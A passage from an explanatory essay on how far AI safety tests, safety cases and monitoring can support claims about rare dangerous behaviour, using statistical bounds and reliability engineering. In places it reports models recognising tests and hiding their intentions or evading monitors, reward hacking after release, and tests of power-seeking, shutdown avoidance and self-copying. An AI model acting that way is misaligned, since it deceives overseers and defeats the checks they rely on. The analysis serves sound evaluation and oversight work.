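Branford and Kraft's other main complaint is that the companies that benefit from a good result often influence the test. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, as described earlier, and Branford and Kraft add that its promise not to train on the problems was only verbal. Developers also write their own thresholds and can change them. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) includes updated thresholds for AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. A revision may well be an improvement, but outsiders can't rule out that it was made to suit the developer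 unless the developer also reports the result under the old wording.

Outside evaluators reduce this conflict of interest, though the developer usually controls what they can see and publish. METR (2026) needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal team to publish its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. For Opus 5.5, METR drafted its summary, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final text. The November terms let METR tell readers when Anthropic had removed something and whether METR's findings depended on it.

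Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's co-founders, defended the removals in a reply that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help other developers go faster and so increase the danger. The argument is serious, but it is also convenient for a company with commercial secrets to protect.

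Benchmark results were part of the evidence for classifying Astra as Critical, and METR's researchers could use them to question Anthropic's own assessment. Branford and Kraft therefore go too far when they argue that many prominent benchmarks only mislead the public and keep outsiders away. They also acknowledge that benchmarks remain in use partly because nobody has a better alternative.

### From scores to safety cases

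A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It divides a main claim into smaller claims and gives evidence for each, with test scores as one of several kinds of evidence. Industries such as nuclear power have long used safety cases. The method suits AI because a single test cannot answer most of the questions involved in a release decision.

Anthropic's August Risk Report is close to a safety case for the risk that a misaligned model causes a catastrophe. In it, Anthropic claims that severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment is very unlikely in the models covered. It bases this claim on its experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, details of how it trained the current models, and the results of alignment tests. Anthropic also argues that if the tests had missed something, monitoring and other safeguards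 would probably prevent a catastrophe.

The structure shows how the claims work together. If a catastrophe requires both a misaligned model and a failure of the safeguards, then

P(catastrophe) = P(misaligned) × P(safeguards fail if misaligned)

Multiplying invented values of 2% and 30% gives 0.6%. The result can be small even when each claim is fairly weak on its own.

One mistake can affect several of the calculation's inputs at once. For example, a model that recognises tests and hides its intentions might also be good at avoiding monitoring. If that possibility raised the two values to 5% and 60%, the result would rise fivefold to 3%. Anthropic lists among the report's limitations that its models may recognise evaluations more often than it believes.

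A long argument can also persuade readers without being right, especially when the developer wrote it. Anthropic included Claude's review of the assessment, which may catch gaps but is hardly independent. Outside review is more valuable. METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted copy of Anthropic's earlier report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, then a revised version.

Reviewing a developer's claims is easier if the developer writes down, before testing, which results would defeat each one. A single working attack would defeat the claim that a model can't attack hardened systems. For a claim that AI has not doubled the pace of research, the developer would have to specify how to measure the pace, how to separate AI's contribution, and what to do if the uncertainty interval for the speedup includes a factor of 2.

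## What does a clean test result show about rare or untested behaviour?

Suppose a developer gives a model 1,000 prompts that might provoke a dangerous behaviour, and the behaviour never occurs. The observed failure rate is 0%, but the true rate may be higher. If the model fails on one prompt in 10,000, a test of this size will still produce no failures about 90% of the time.

### The rule of three

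If the model fails on each prompt independently with probability p, the chance of n clean results in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which a clean test would have only a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this rule to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*. Some surgeons were claiming no deaths, or even no complications, in a series of operations. Iwasaki and Yoshida (2005) explain the rule as meaning that after no adverse events in n patients, three events in another n patients would be quite possible.

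| Clean independent trials | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows in ten million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 300 |
| 3,000,000 | one in a million | 10 |

The last column gives an upper limit, and the real number may be zero. A single failure raises the bound on the failure rate from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so a developer who saw one failure would need about 4.7 million trials to support a claim that the rate is below one in a million.

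*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* criticises the use of such bounds as cautious estimates, because they may distort later calculations. For example, a developer who tested for 20 dangerous behaviours, saw none of them and added up the 0.3% bounds would get 6%, although the 20 rates are very unlikely to all be at their limits. The paper recommends a Bayesian analysis that uses everything known beforehand, and warns that priors meant to be neutral can give different results. A prior that treats all failure rates as equally plausible gives 3/n again, while the Jeffreys prior, also standard, gives 1.9/n. With 1,000 trials, both bounds are far too high to support a claimed failure rate of one in a million.

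### Prompts from the same template

Developers often produce test prompts by filling in templates, and prompts from one template tend to succeed or fail together. If each template supplies m prompts and their results have a correlation of ρ, the test is worth about

n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

independent prompts. For 1,000 prompts made from 50 templates of 20, with a correlation of 0.5, that is 1,000/10.5, or about 95. The upper bound rises from 0.3% to about 3%, which allows 300,000 failures in ten million uses.

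A correlation of 0.5 could arise if the model handles most templates safely but fails on about half of the prompts from a few weak ones. Twenty prompts from a weak template would almost certainly include a failure, so a clean test shows that none of the 50 tested templates is weak. By the rule of three, up to 6% of all possible templates could still be weak. Since about half of their prompts would fail, the overall failure rate could be as high as 3%. This limit is approximate because other patterns with the same correlation can give a smaller one.

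Using more templates lowers the bound much more than writing more prompts for each one. With 500 templates of two prompts each, the same 1,000 prompts would be equivalent to about 670 independent ones, and the bound would be 0.45%.

A clean test can't be used to estimate the correlation between results, because every result is the same. Even the clustered standard error is zero, so the evaluator has to estimate the correlation from earlier tests in which models failed, or assume a value.

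### Asking the same question 10,000 times

Most safety tests sample only one or a few answers to each prompt. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) checked how much this misses. They gave five open models 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark, without tricks to get around the models' safety training, and used a model to judge which answers were harmful.

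| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one attempt | Requests with at least one harmful answer, 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The models' ranking also depended on the number of attempts. At first, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen did, but after 1,000 attempts it had done so for more requests than Qwen.

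These figures partly depend on the judge. If it wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000, a safe model would appear to fail on 63% of requests after 10,000 attempts at each. The model also always chose the most likely word for the answers in the one-attempt column, but chose words partly at random for the repeated attempts. Still, even a few real harmful answers would show that a refusal on the first attempt doesn't guarantee a refusal on the next.

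Sampling 10,000 answers to every prompt takes a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues used importance sampling. They altered the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, then weighted each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. Suppose 50 of 500 answers from the altered model are harmful, and each was 1,000 times more likely under the altered model than under the original. The estimate for the original model is then 50/500 × 1/1,000, or one in 10,000. On the study's benchmarks, importance sampling gave about the same estimates as ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers.

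The method requires access to the model's internals, which outside evaluators of commercial models rarely have. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) presents RareTrap, an alternative for models that evaluators can only query. It estimates how often prompts make a model use extreme amounts of computing resources, and the study applied it to ten open models and two frontier ones. The estimate still applies only to the population of prompts the evaluator chooses.

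### Lessons from aircraft and cars

Engineers faced these limits long before language models. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered flight software with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission. Such software would run for about 10 billion hours on average before failing, which would take 1.14 million years with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

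Fixing faults as they appear doesn't avoid the problem. Butler and Finelli fitted a curve to a program whose failure rate had fallen from 98% of inputs to less than 0.1% as testers removed bugs. Extrapolating from the curve, they estimated that reaching the one-in-a-billion target would require removing 23 bugs, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion with Bayesian methods. For an observer who starts with no knowledge of the failure rate, the chance that a system will run for a further time t after a failure-free test of length t₀ is

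t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure has an even chance of running another 1,000 hours without one. To show an even chance of a billion failure-free hours, a test would have to run for a billion hours without a failure.

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, applied the equation behind the rule of three to self-driving cars. US drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Showing with 95% confidence that self-driving cars are no worse would take 275 million miles without a death, which 100 cars driving day and night would cover in about 12.5 years. If self-driving cars caused deaths at the same rate as human drivers, estimating that rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so showing the same for injuries would take about four million miles without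 one. Test driving can therefore support claims about injuries but not, in practice, about deaths.

Language models are easier to test in one respect, because a developer can run thousands of copies at once, which makes a test of three million short prompts expensive but possible. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini look back at their earlier paper and accept that cheaper computing has made much longer simulated tests feasible. They point out that other doubts then become more important, including whether the test software and the method of judging results can be trusted. If a model judge misses half of all failures, three million clean verdicts support an upper bound on the failure rate of two in a million instead of one in a million. The verdicts support no bound on any kind of failure that the judge never recognises.

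### Better averages with the same worst cases

A model with a better average score can still fail more often in rare, dangerous situations. Suppose an old model mishandles 2% of ordinary requests and a new one 1%. One request in 100,000 is dangerous, and on those the old model fails 10% of the time and the new one 50%. Over ten million requests, ordinary failures drop from about 200,000 to 100,000, while dangerous failures rise from 10 to 50. The overall failure rate drops by almost exactly one percentage point, and a test of 1,000 random requests would probably contain no dangerous requests.

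Developers find and fix common failures first, so averages can improve quickly while rare failures change little. Littlewood and Strigini show the same effect in test data from a command and control system. Between its 40th and 130th failures, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. They also cite a study of large software systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

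### Forecasting failures from a small sample

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict failures that a test is too small to reveal. They measured each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that an answer to it shows the behaviour, instead of recording whether the prompt produced a harmful answer. A prompt with a probability of one in a million looks safe in an ordinary test, but that probability still indicates how close the model is to failing.

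The method looks at how these probabilities grow among the riskiest prompts. If Q(n) is the level that only one prompt in n exceeds, the method assumes that, for large n, the logarithm of Q(n) follows a power law:

−log Q(n) = c × n^(−k)

Suppose the riskiest one in 100 prompts have a probability above one in 100 million of producing the behaviour, and the riskiest one in 1,000 have a probability above one in 10,000. The number of zeros in the probability has halved, from eight to four, for prompts that are ten times rarer. If that pattern continued, one prompt in 10,000 would have a probability above one in 100, and one in 100,000 would have a probability above one in ten. In practice, Jones and colleagues fit the line used for this extrapolation to the ten riskiest prompts in the test.

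In the main experiment, a Claude model wrote 100,000 questions about making each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. The researchers used 100 to 1,000 of these questions to forecast the highest probability that any one of 10,000 to 90,000 others would elicit harmful information. To keep costs down, they mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which misses other ways of giving the same information.

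The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell-shaped curve to all the prompts. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that figure covers the same forecasts, those outside the factor-of-ten range must have been off by a factor of more than 1,000 on average, though mostly for very small probabilities.

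In another experiment, the researchers gave a model 100,000 different sets of instructions for roles such as sales or medical assistant, then used multiple-choice questions to test whether it would seek power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere. Forecasts of how often the instructions would lead to such choices were off by a factor of about 11 on average, compared with more than 10,000 for the simpler method. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a model's choices on a synthetic test may not predict what it would do in an open-ended task.

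A forecast from ten prompts depends heavily on which ten end up in the sample. The method can also miss a fault unrelated to the other failures. If one request in ten million triggers such a fault, the riskiest prompts in a sample of 1,000 contain no trace of it, and the forecast will not account for it. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend to billions of queries, but they tested it only up to about a thousand times the size of the original sample. Their results are good evidence that a developer can estimate rare failures better this way than by counting failures in a test that finds none, but weaker evidence that the estimates hold at the scale of a full deployment.

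### What a larger sample can't fix

All these methods assume that the test resembles real use. If a share s of uses is unlike anything in the test, then

overall failure rate = (1 − s) × rate on tested uses + s × rate on untested uses

A clean test result doesn't limit the failure rate on uses the test didn't cover. If 1% of uses are untested, the overall failure rate could be 1% even after a billion clean trials, if all of those uses fail.

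Basing a test on real conversations can make it more realistic. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took conversations between ChatGPT users and an earlier OpenAI model, removed the model's last reply and had a new model write one. Where a type of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common after release, the method had predicted the direction of the change correctly in 92% of comparable cases. Predictions based on a set of deliberately difficult prompts were correct in 54%, roughly the same as guessing.

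Predicting the actual rates was harder. For GPT-5.4, the simulation did no better overall than assuming the previous model's rates would stay the same. It predicted a rate of 1.7 per 100,000 for "calculator hacking", a way for the model to exploit its training rewards, but the rate after release was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one, such as tools that behaved differently. Simulating more conversations in the same environment would have made the estimates more precise without correcting these errors.

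Users who search for failures can find even rare ones. If a model fails once in 1,000 attempts on average, someone who makes 3,000 independent attempts has a 95% chance of causing at least one failure. Attackers also learn from each refusal and share the prompts that work, so their success rate can rise over time. Jones and colleagues tested only attackers who don't adapt. Angell and colleagues found that, even without an attacker, rewording a request could change the chance of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

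Running more prompts doesn't make up for weak elicitation. If a hacking test runs in a harness that cuts the model off before it can finish an attack, 10,000 failed attempts are no better evidence than 100 that the model can't hack. Better elicitation may reveal the ability, but Jones and colleagues warn that evaluators searching for hidden behaviour can also look in the wrong place.

A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Suppose it recognises 80% of the prompts in a 1,000-prompt test and always behaves well on those. Only the other 200 show what it does when it thinks the situation is real, so the bound rises from 0.3% to 1.5%. If it recognises every prompt, the test provides no evidence about its behaviour elsewhere. Williams and colleagues found that models showed signs of recognising a test far more often in traditional evaluations than in simulations built from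 real conversations, where the rate was close to that in actual use. This makes the simulations more credible, though evaluators can count only the recognition they detect.

### What one failure proves

A clean test result puts an upper bound on how often a behaviour occurs under the tested conditions, but it can't prove that the behaviour is impossible. A single confirmed failure is enough to prove that it is possible, which is why one working attack on a hardened browser was such strong evidence about GPT-6 Astra.

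A real failure, as opposed to a mistake by the judge, shows that a behaviour is possible but not how common it is. One failure in 1,000 independent trials is compatible with a true rate from about 0.003% to 0.56%, at 95% confidence. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) makes the same distinction about red-teaming, in which testers search for prompts that break a model. A determined search may find a failure so contrived that no ordinary user would encounter it.

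How frequently a failure occurs often matters little for a dangerous capability, because an attacker can reuse a method that works once, but it matters a lot for an assistant's tendency to deceive its users. Researchers are therefore also looking for ways to find failures that are likely to happen in practice. *PosteriorBench* (2026) tests algorithms that try to sample a model's failures in proportion to how often the model would naturally produce them, so that developers can see what typical misbehaviour looks like.

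Repeating a test until it comes out clean removes most of the clean result's value as evidence. If a model's true failure rate is one in 1,000, a test of 1,000 fresh prompts will be clean 37% of the time. A developer who runs five such tests has a 90% chance of getting at least one clean result to publish. Small changes to the model between tests make this harder to notice, because a clean result then appears to come from an improved version.

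### Can other evidence fill the gap?

Developers can reply that besides testing the model, they monitor it, release it in stages and study how it works. A writer in the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* raises a similar objection to Kalra and Paddock. The writer argues that nobody would build a self-driving car without many precautions, so the question is how much the test miles add to the confidence that already existed. The writer took this approach in their own research and still found strong claims hard to prove.

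Monitoring can greatly reduce harm. If a model fails in at most 0.3% of uses and a monitor stops 99% of those failures, the upper limit on the expected number that get through in ten million uses falls from 30,000 to 300. But by the rule of three, supporting the 99% figure would require the monitor to catch about 300 failures without missing any. A clean test has no failures to catch, so the developer has to create artificial ones, which may be easier to detect than real ones.

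The calculation also assumes that the monitor is no worse on the cases where the model fails than on other cases. Littlewood and Strigini describe experiments in which separate teams wrote programs for the same task, so that one program could compensate for another's mistakes. Reliability improved, but by much less than it would have if the programs had failed independently. One reason is that some inputs are difficult for every program, and some could likewise be difficult for both a model and its monitor.

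Staged release has the advantage of providing evidence from real use. Suppose a developer first allows 100,000 uses and sees no failures. The upper bound on the failure rate is then 0.003%, provided the developer would have noticed any failure and later users behave like the first ones. Yet for an observer with no earlier knowledge, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives only a 1% chance of reaching ten million uses without a failure. Staged release is therefore best suited to failures that the developer can detect and repair while few people are affected, and not to catastrophes, where a repair after the first failure comes too late.

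Evidence about how a model works could in principle add the most, because it can justify strong confidence before testing starts. Suppose such evidence makes researchers 90% sure that a model lacks a fault that would cause a failure once in 10,000 uses. A thousand clean trials would lower the chance that the fault exists only from 10% to 9.1%, while 30,000 would lower it to about 0.6%. After the smaller test, nearly all the confidence still comes from the earlier evidence, so the conclusion depends more on the quality of that evidence than on the clean result.

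Evidence for the safety of conventional software can include a mathematical proof, but Littlewood and Strigini point out that a proof applies to a formal description of the system and its surroundings, which may not match reality. Past success is also limited evidence. If ten earlier products from the same process all met their safety target, and nothing else is known, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives the eleventh a (10 + 1)/(10 + 2) chance of meeting its target, or about 92%. The formula assumes that the eleventh product is as similar to the first ten as they were to each other, which is doubtful for a new AI model with new abilities.

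Combining several kinds of evidence does support stronger claims, but Littlewood and Strigini expected the gain to fall well short of what the most critical systems need. They suggested designing the surrounding system so that it doesn't depend on complex software being extremely reliable. UK nuclear guidelines at the time did not allow anyone to assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, and plants also used separate safety mechanisms.

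A company could treat an AI agent the same way, letting it prepare payments but having a simple, separate program block any above a fixed limit. About 30,000 independent, realistic trials without a failure would support the claim that the agent fails less than once in 10,000 attempts, and engineers could check the simpler program much more thoroughly. The agent would be less useful, because people would have to handle the largest payments themselves.
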